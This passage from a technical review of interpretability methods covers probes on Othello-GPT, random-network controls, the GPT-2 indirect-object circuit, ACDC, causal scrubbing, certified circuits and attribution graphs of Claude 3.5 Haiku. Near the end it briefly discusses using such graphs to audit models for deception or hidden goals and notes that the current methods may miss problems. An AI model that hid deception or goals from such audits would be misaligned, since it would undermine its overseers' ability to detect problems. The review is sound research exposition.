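Both teams tested whether the network uses this representation by changing it and observing the predicted moves. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified one square as a different colour, and repeated this at each layer from the fourth onward. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vector for the desired label, multiplied by a constant, to the activations at every layer. Both teams compared the predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed.

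| Edit | Average errors without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence that the network uses the board representation. The results on unreachable boards are especially convincing because no game in the training data could have produced those boards.

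The network may still have other ways to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the whole board was readable with the earliest at which the predicted moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Edits still worked late in the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the team suggested that several circuits run in parallel. The claim that the network works out the board and then the moves is therefore at best incomplete for the second half of a game.

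Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when several kinds of information are readable from the same activations, an ordinary probe cannot show which of them the network relies on. They repeatedly retrained Othello networks on small datasets in which each board had a random label of 0 or 1, then checked whether the networks gave the same answer for different move sequences leading to the same board. The networks generalised more by the set of legal next moves than by the board itself. Saying that "the network has a model of the board" therefore suggests more than the editing experiments established. The result is still compatible with those experiments, since a network could use the board to find the legal moves and then carry mainly the moves forward.

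### How the network computes the board

Researchers understand best how the network finds empty squares. A square never becomes empty again after someone plays on it, so the network only needs a list of past moves. Nanda and colleagues showed from the weights that attention heads in the first layer pass this list along. A probe for empty squares was 76.8 percent accurate before that attention step and 98.9 percent accurate right after it.

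Ownership is harder, because it depends on the order of the captures. A program would replay the game move by move, but a game can last 60 moves and the network has only 8 layers. The network seems to rely partly on local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron, found in earlier work, that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is often right, but it fails if the mover has no other disc further along the row, since A4 then captures nothing there. Other parts of the network have to correct the mistake.

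Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting each neuron with a decision tree, a sequence of up to four yes-or-no questions about the game. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The team then switched off the neurons whose rules matched one particular pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move lost at least 90 percent of its probability in 34 percent of positions with that pattern, compared with 8 percent of positions where a different pattern made it legal. The rules therefore identify relevant neurons, but in most positions with the pattern the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they are missing other mechanisms. The neurons that fit rules best are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the network turns the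 board state into moves. Neurons in the earlier layers, which compute the board state, fit less well.

They also tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board. After they deleted the directions that their probe used, a retrained probe's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 percent, which they take as proof that the representation is unique. This is good evidence against a second linear copy, but 33 percent is oddly low. A probe that always answered "empty" scored about 53 percent in Li and colleagues' data, so the retrained probe may have been poorly trained.

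*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaces the 192 separate directions of a linear probe (64 squares times three labels) with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. The new probe turns the activations into a matrix B and scores each pairing of a square and a label as rᵀBf. It reaches 99 percent accuracy with about 58 percent of the linear probe's parameters, and edits based on it also change the network's moves as expected. The paper shows how the network stores the board state but doesn't explain how the network computes it.

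Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move breaks. They left causal tests to future work. They also measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves, which rises during the game to 7.1 percent at move 58. The 0.01 percent figure from 2022 counted only the top prediction. A formal account of Othello-GPT would also have to explain the probability on illegal moves, because it is not exactly true that the network computes the legal moves.

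### Random labels and random networks

Even the claim that information is present needs a control, because a flexible probe can learn a task largely by itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed one in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). If the real task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task gives each distinct word a fixed random label, so "cat" might always count as a verb. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. One probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) was about 94 percent accurate on the real task but also 74.48 percent accurate on random labels, a selectivity of only 19.8 points.

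However, low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for such a control task is a pure memoriser. The control therefore measures how well a probe can memorise a word list, and memorisation is only one of the ways a probe can mislead.

Newer controls target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes outperformed this control in all 50 comparisons at the main layers.

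Another control keeps the labels and randomises the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that responded to the people's emotions. Similarly, when Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, a language network, a probe could still predict better than chance whether a film review was positive. Random layers scramble the words of a review but do not erase them, so a probe can use words that the network never learned to interpret.

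The problem also affects methods that do not start from labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, features from randomised networks often scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. However, features from random networks tended to respond to single tokens, while those from trained networks became more varied in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are insufficient evidence of learned computation, but do not claim that the features of trained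 networks are meaningless.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the network the explanation is meant to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error. They should then report the remaining error and uncertainty, and test the finding against explicit alternatives.

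The simplest alternative is a network with the same design and random weights. Researchers apply their method to the real network and to B random ones, and count the number n of random networks that score at least as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1).

If 6 of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 7/101, or about 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If none do, p is about 0.01. With one random network, p cannot fall below 0.5, however large the gap.

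On the film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random versions. A probe for the locations of places, in a language model with 160 million weights, did clearly better on the final layers than on random layers that received the same trained word vectors. The Othello probes would very likely also pass a comparison with random networks, since their error rate was 1.7 percent on the trained network and 26 percent on a random one.

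Passing such a test makes it implausible that random weights would give the same result. It does not show whether the network uses the information, and several incompatible explanations may fit the same data equally well. Richer experiments can reduce these uncertainties, but their results still describe only a sample. If a claim about Othello-GPT holds in all of 1,000 randomly drawn games, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3 percent of games drawn the same way. This estimate is useful, but it is not a proof, and it does not apply to games chosen to break the claim.

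## A circuit in GPT-2 tested by replacing activations

Circuit researchers try to identify which components of a network produce a behaviour and what each one contributes. The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object.

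The team generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. It measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, before the model turns scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.56). The right name scored higher in 99.3 percent of prompts, but this comparison ignores every other word the model could choose. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on the task at only about 80 percent.

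### What the heads do

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that appears twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven groups, that do roughly this:

| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
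| Induction heads | Record the same position by attending from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this signal to the final "to" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over if someone disables the name movers |

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. For each prompt, it made a second version with three unrelated names ("When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi..."), so that there was no right answer. It then ran the original prompt but replaced one head's output with its value from the second version, only along the direct route to a chosen destination. A large fall in the logit difference meant that the head carried useful information along that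 route.

Three heads, called name movers, stood out when the destination was the final scores. To check that they copy names, the team passed names through the heads' weights. The same name came out among the top five words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The next destination was the part of the name movers that determines where they attend, which led to four S-inhibition heads. The team continued in this way back to the start of the sentence.

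When the team disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. From that experiment alone, a researcher would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(M) be the whole model's average logit difference, 3.56. Let F(C) be the average when only the circuit C works normally and every other head is stuck at its average value over the three-name prompts. Wang and colleagues defined three tests:

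- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's score.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of circuit heads that one removes from both the circuit and the model.
- Minimality: for every head, there should be some set K such that removing the head as well as K makes a real difference. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1 percent of the model's score.

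Faithfulness can't detect missing heads. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the model, with a gap of 0.1. The test also provides little evidence about the MLPs, because the team left them running throughout. Disabling all of them after the first layer destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

The completeness test is meant to detect parts missing from the circuit, but the 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Random subsets and whole groups gave small gaps. A search that picked heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible found a gap of 3.09, nearly the model's entire score, so the circuit is incomplete.

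Minimality shows that each head matters under some condition, chosen separately for that head, so a smaller circuit might still be enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six published circuits and found that removing 20 percent of the edges from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

The circuit helped the team predict a failure. The model relies on detecting which name is repeated, so repeating both names should cause errors. When the team added "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23 percent of prompts, up from 0.7 percent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them.

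### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the patching work into an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose edges carry each component's output to later components. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 such edges. Starting from the output, ACDC takes each edge in turn:

1. It replaces the value on the edge with the value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names.
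2. It measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original model's.
3. If this step has increased the distance by less than a threshold τ, it removes the edge for good.

One test used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. If 30,000 removals each do just under τ of damage, the final circuit could be almost 30,000τ away from the model. Conmy and colleagues also report that the results depend heavily on the measure and the corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which ACDC visited the edges. On the names task, ACDC found the negative name movers only at very small thresholds, and not at all when it optimised the logit difference.

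### Causal scrubbing

ACDC returns a list of edges but does not show what they compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a claim about what they compute. The researcher writes the supposed algorithm as a small graph and states which part of the network carries out each step. The method then replaces activations with values from other inputs wherever the replacement should make no difference if the claim is true.

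Suppose a network takes three numbers, and the claim is that component A checks whether the first exceeds 3, component B checks the second, and the output depends on whether either check succeeds. On the input (5, 6, 7), the method may give A the activation it has on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. It can take anything that depends only on the third number from a random input. It makes all such replacements at once, from the output back to the inputs, and compares average performance before and after. (Interchange interventions, a related test, also check that the output changes when it should.)

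Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The team's full explanation recovered 72 percent of the network's performance. For heads that continue repeated patterns in a two-layer language model, the standard explanation recovered only 35 percent. Allowing information to flow along several more routes raised the figure to 86 percent.

A high score shows that average performance on this dataset is preserved when one scrambles everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation. The explanation can still be wrong. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the test does not show which of them a component detects. An explanation that ignores inhibiting parts, such as the negative name movers, can also score too well. The dataset can also lack rare cases. For the earlier function g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 5·ReLU(x − 100), the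 claim that the third unit is irrelevant gets a perfect score on any dataset of numbers up to 100, because every replacement value is zero.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability within months. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. A commenter replied that causal scrubbing had worked well on several tiny models, which is compatible with his view.

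### How the patching method changes the score

The 87 percent figure for the GPT-2 circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

Researchers can replace an activation with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on one other prompt (resampling). A component that outputs 7 on every prompt carries no information about the names, but later components may rely on the 7. Replacing the 7 with zero would then disrupt those components, while the other two methods would leave it unchanged.

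Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The program needs each character's position, and positions are the same for every input, so the edge that carries them belongs to the circuit under zero patching but not under resampling. Conmy and colleagues had searched with resampled values and compared the results with the circuit for zero patching. When the search and the reference circuit both used resampling, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

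For the GPT-2 circuit, with its 26 heads unchanged, other choices moved the score as follows:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Patch edges instead of whole heads | Much higher; median well above 100% in one version |
| Use resampled values instead of averages | Lower |
| Patch at every token position | Lower |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first ("John and Mary") | Higher than with the other order |
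| Average the percentages of single prompts | Much higher |

A score above 100 percent means that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right name is larger than the model's. A two-prompt example shows the arithmetic behind the last row. Suppose the model's logit differences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 3.5/4.1, or 85 percent. The average of the ratios is (75 + 500)/2, or about 288 percent.

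On single prompts, Miller and colleagues saw scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that this variation is largely benign. The extreme scores occur mostly on prompts where the model barely prefers either answer, so calculating the score means dividing by a number close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tends to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues are probably right about the extreme scores, but a formal account needs a limit on the absolute gap for every prompt in its domain, and neither paper provides one.

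### Circuits that change with the prompts

Even with a fixed procedure, new prompts can produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, redrew their datasets 100 times for three tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion weights. They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

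On one of the Llama models, changing the search settings could reduce the overlap with a typical circuit to less than 0.1. Some of the circuits involved had fewer than a dozen edges, and their predictions differed from the model's on about 70 percent of prompts, so they were poor as well as unstable. Méloux and colleagues note that instability does not prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, because some of the instability may be noise that better methods could remove. Wu and colleagues support this with a new way of scoring edges, which gave overlaps about as high as the standard method's or higher.

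Better scoring did not remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a single circuit for a whole task. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), however, reports that in models with 7 and 12 billion weights, rewording an instruction changed the circuit only about as much as drawing new data did. The two results may be compatible, since a reworded instruction leaves most of the prompt unchanged, while a new template changes the sentence itself. But *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a prompt for the names task where the circuit found from the prompt itself failed on it, while circuits found from paraphrases succeeded.

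### Certified Circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) offers a proof of stability. Its method works with any circuit discovery algorithm. It deletes each prompt in the dataset with a fixed probability p, runs the algorithm on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. The method certifies an edge as "in" if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, and as "out" if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the edge out of the final circuit.

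The guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

For the names task, τ was 0.90 and p was 0.95, which gives r = 9. A random subset omits all nine changed prompts with probability 0.95^9, or 0.63, and the algorithm's input is then the same as before. The changes can therefore affect at most 37 percent of the votes. An edge with more than 90 percent support keeps at least 53 percent, which is still a majority. With ten changes, the guaranteed support falls just below half.

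The paper states that the certified circuit remains unchanged, but this argument supports a slightly weaker claim. An edge whose support drops to 53 percent keeps its majority but falls below the 90 percent threshold, so a new run on the edited prompts could abstain on it.

The certified circuits were also smaller. On the names task, the certified circuit used 12.9 percent of the model's edges, compared with 30 percent for the standard method, and both circuits gave the right answer on every ordinary test prompt. On the task with years, the figures were 1 and 4 percent. On names prompts with added distractions, the certified circuit needed 48.7 percent of the edges and the standard one 80 percent. The proof holds with 99.9 percent confidence, but it covers only which edges belong to the circuit, not the accuracy figures, which were measured on 100 test prompts.

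Stability does not prove that a circuit matches the network. If an algorithm ignored the data and always returned the same wrong edges, those edges would win every vote and be certified. Stability can also preserve a mistake. Suppose a dataset contains 100 numbers, all below 100, and a discovery algorithm includes the third unit of g only when it sees a number above 100. Every vote excludes the unit, so the method certifies it as "out". If nine of the numbers are then replaced with 200, the unit adds 500 to the output on each of them. But 63 percent of the random subsets contain none of the nine, so the majority still excludes the unit, as the certificate guarantees. Showing that a circuit matches its network requires a proof about the outputs over a whole region of inputs, which is a different and much harder problem.

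## Attribution graphs of a production language model

The GPT-2 circuit for names consists of attention heads, and the MLPs were left running throughout the tests of it. A fuller account has to explain the MLPs too. Describing them neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic instead trained a more interpretable network to imitate the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model, and drew graphs of how the new network arrived at particular answers.

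### Superposition

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Two numbers can hold three concepts, for example, if the network gives each concept its own direction in the plane:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose only the second concept is present, so the activation vector is u₂. Its dot products with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. A ReLU turns these into 0, 1 and 0, which correctly identifies the concept. But the first number in the activation vector changes for all three concepts. If the first two concepts occur together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot product with each of their directions is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

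### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from a network's activations. It takes an activation vector h and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The vector z has one entry for each feature, and there are usually many more features than entries in h. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing h. The second adds up the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

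A sparse autoencoder breaks up a vector but not the computation that produced it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that a feature after an MLP can depend on earlier features through a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Researchers can measure that dependence on one input, but it may differ on the next. A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the MLP. It uses the same two formulas, but it receives the MLP's input x and learns to predict its output:

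‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Once transcoders stand in for the MLPs, the direct effect of feature i on a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is

zᵢ·(dᵢ · eⱼ),

where dᵢ is the vector that feature i adds to the residual stream and eⱼ is the vector that feature j uses to read from it. Only zᵢ depends on the input. The dot product comes from the weights, so it is the same for every text.

Dunefsky and colleagues used this to interpret features without looking at any text that activated them. The word fragments that most strongly drove one GPT-2 feature included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Polish surnames. They also examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from another model, without knowing which kind each was. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

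### Making the replacement exact on one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of every layer so far:

ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ·a₁ + W₂→ℓ·a₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ·a_ℓ

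Here a₁ holds the activations of the features in layer 1, and so on for later layers. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement network. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50 percent of the time. To leave out trivial tokens, the test included only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. The figure does not apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had nearly twice the reconstruction error of the research model's. Barez and colleagues still gave a figure of about 50 percent in their November 2026 survey.

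The replacement network's output differs from the original's half the time, which makes it a poor explanation of the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore corrected it separately for each prompt. They recorded the original model's attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors and kept these fixed. At every token and layer, they then added an error node, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The corrected replacement matches the original's activations and output scores exactly on that prompt.

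This exactness is guaranteed however bad the transcoder is, because the error node contains whatever the replacement fails to explain. For example, let |x| replace g, the three-unit network that equals |x| up to 100 and adds 5·(x − 100) above that. At 101, g outputs 106 and the replacement outputs 101, so the error node is 5. The patched replacement, |x| + 5, is exact at 101, but at 102 it outputs 107 while g outputs 112. A replacement that always output zero would also be exact at 101 once patched, with an error node of 106.

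Fixing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes all direct effects between features linear. The graph has an edge from feature s to feature t with the value

A(s→t) = a_s·w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes between them, including those through attention heads. The total input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs.

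Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If the matrix A contains these values, A² gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and

A + A² + A³ + …

gives the total influence of each node on every other. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges.

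### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. For one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku gave the answer "Austin" with a probability of 98 percent. It might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The team labelled the features by looking at texts that activated them and at the words they promoted, then grouped related features by hand. The graph contained these paths:

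- "Dallas" features activate features related to Texas.
- "Capital" features activate features that promote the names of capital cities.
- The Texas and capital-city groups together raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through features that promote "Austin" specifically.
- A shortcut leads from "Dallas" directly to the features that promote "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested these paths in Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas features but left the capital-city group largely unchanged, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the capital-city group made Haiku give answers that were not capitals.

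In another experiment, the team suppressed the Texas features and added features that it had found with similar prompts about other places. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Features added | Multiplier | Haiku's top answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria (92%) |
| China | 8 | Beijing (66%) |
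| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople (93%) |

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain these answers. Haiku evidently has an internal representation of the larger place and can use it to find the capital. The experiment does not show how much of the original 98 percent came through the representation of Texas and how much through the shortcut.

The interventions were also stronger than anything that happens in normal operation. Ameisen and colleagues say that setting features to zero often has too little effect, and they suspect this is because their features capture the mechanisms only partly. Some of the agreement with the graph is automatic because the procedure fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that point have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the changes in Haiku's answers as their most important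 evidence.

*ADAG* (2026) cites very similar circuitry in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the finding is not limited to Haiku. Researchers had interpreted the Llama graphs by hand too, and *ADAG* automates that work by clustering the features and having a language model describe each cluster.

### What the error nodes hide

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node ends there. On some prompts, error nodes dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

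Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter. It measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt, so if features explain 90 percent of the input at every step, a path of five steps retains 0.9^5, or 59 percent.

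*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improved both scores by letting all layers share a budget of 360 active features per token. Over 100 prompts, completeness averaged 0.902, up from 0.894 when each layer had a fixed budget, and the replacement score averaged 0.617, up from 0.577. These gains are modest, and 38 percent of the influence on the output still came from error nodes.

A better replacement score also does not guarantee that the whole replacement network matches the original model more closely. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the score as a measure of how well the transcoder reconstructs each MLP's output. On a measure of how well the whole network matches the original, transcoders did substantially worse than a replacement that kept a limited number of the model's own neurons. This result supports researchers who think neurons are readable enough without being replaced.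 Both measures are averages over samples, so neither gives a worst-case bound.

### Why the model attends where it does

An attribution graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why, because the method takes the attention patterns from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally". It omits the interesting step, in which an attention head found what had followed "Aunt" before. Researchers had already explained that step in much smaller models with older methods. Similarly, when Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that it attended to option B but not how it determined that B was correct.

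An attention score determines how strongly one token attends to another. It is a product of two vectors, so researchers can split it into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. With a hundred active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for each attention head. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through these interactions and adds them to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for a small number of readable components in the attention scores. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying individual heads.

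This work addresses the most serious gap in the 2025 graphs but does not close it. Explaining one attention score does not explain the whole pattern, because the share of attention each token receives also depends on the scores of all the others. Freezing the patterns also remains common. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still freezes them in adapting the method to a model that handles both images and text.

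### Labels and mechanisms

Addition is a good test of the labels that people give to features, because researchers can run every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record when each feature is active. For 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer, and the two combine to give 95. One feature on the last-digit path is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9.

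Ameisen and colleagues report that they made many mistakes when labelling such features from example texts alone. They mistook one for a "sum ends in 5" feature because a 5 usually followed in the examples. They expect the problem to be worse for concepts like refusal, where nobody can list all the cases. Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all of them.

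Even with perfect labels, the replacement model might take different steps from the original. When the 18-layer research model completed the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen features activating one another, while the cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features in the first layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read but misrepresents the mechanism if the research model really uses such a chain.

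To check for such differences, the team made the same small changes to the activations of this model and its patched replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences between the effects then grew considerably from layer to layer.

### Other prompts

An attribution graph covers one output token on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter. They had not scaled the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens, and interpreting a single graph could take a researcher more than an hour.

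Connections derived from the weights alone are the natural basis for a more general account because they do not change with the prompt. But millions of features share the residual stream, and many have strong connections to features that are never active at the same time. Ameisen and colleagues filtered out these connections using statistics on which features are active together. This made the remaining connections easier to interpret, but it also made the account depend on a sample again. The filter also tends to discard connections through which one feature reliably keeps another inactive, because those two features are never active together either.

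Lindsey and colleagues hope that such graphs will eventually help auditors look for deception or hidden goals. They caution that if their current method found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence of safety, because the method has a significant chance of missing a real problem.

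## Matching a network to a program step by step

Researchers build an attribution graph from what a network did on one prompt. They can also write a short program that might describe the network on every input, then test whether the network goes through the same steps. A program suits a formal account because its intermediate results have names and engineers already know how to compare a program with a requirement. But a network has only activations, not named variables such as "the sum so far", so researchers have to define what it means for the network to take the same steps as the program.

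Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop a definition from the theory of cause and effect. A researcher chooses an alignment, which assigns to each program variable a group of activations and a rule for translating their values into a value of the variable. No activation may belong to two groups, and the alignment can leave some activations out. Let τ translate the network's whole state into program variables, and let ω turn a change to the network into the corresponding change to the program. The program is an abstraction of the network if

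τ(network run with change i) = program run with change ω(i)

for every change i in a stated set. In other words, changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the change and then running the program.

### Two ways to add three numbers

Here is a program that adds three numbers in two steps:

s = a + b

output = s + c

The standard change is an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses to test whether a network's activations play the role of program variables. The researcher runs the program on one input, the base, but gives one variable the value it has on another input, the source. With the base (2, 3, 4), the program normally outputs 9. If s comes from the source (10, 20, 30), then s is 10 + 20 = 30 and the program outputs 30 + 4 = 34.

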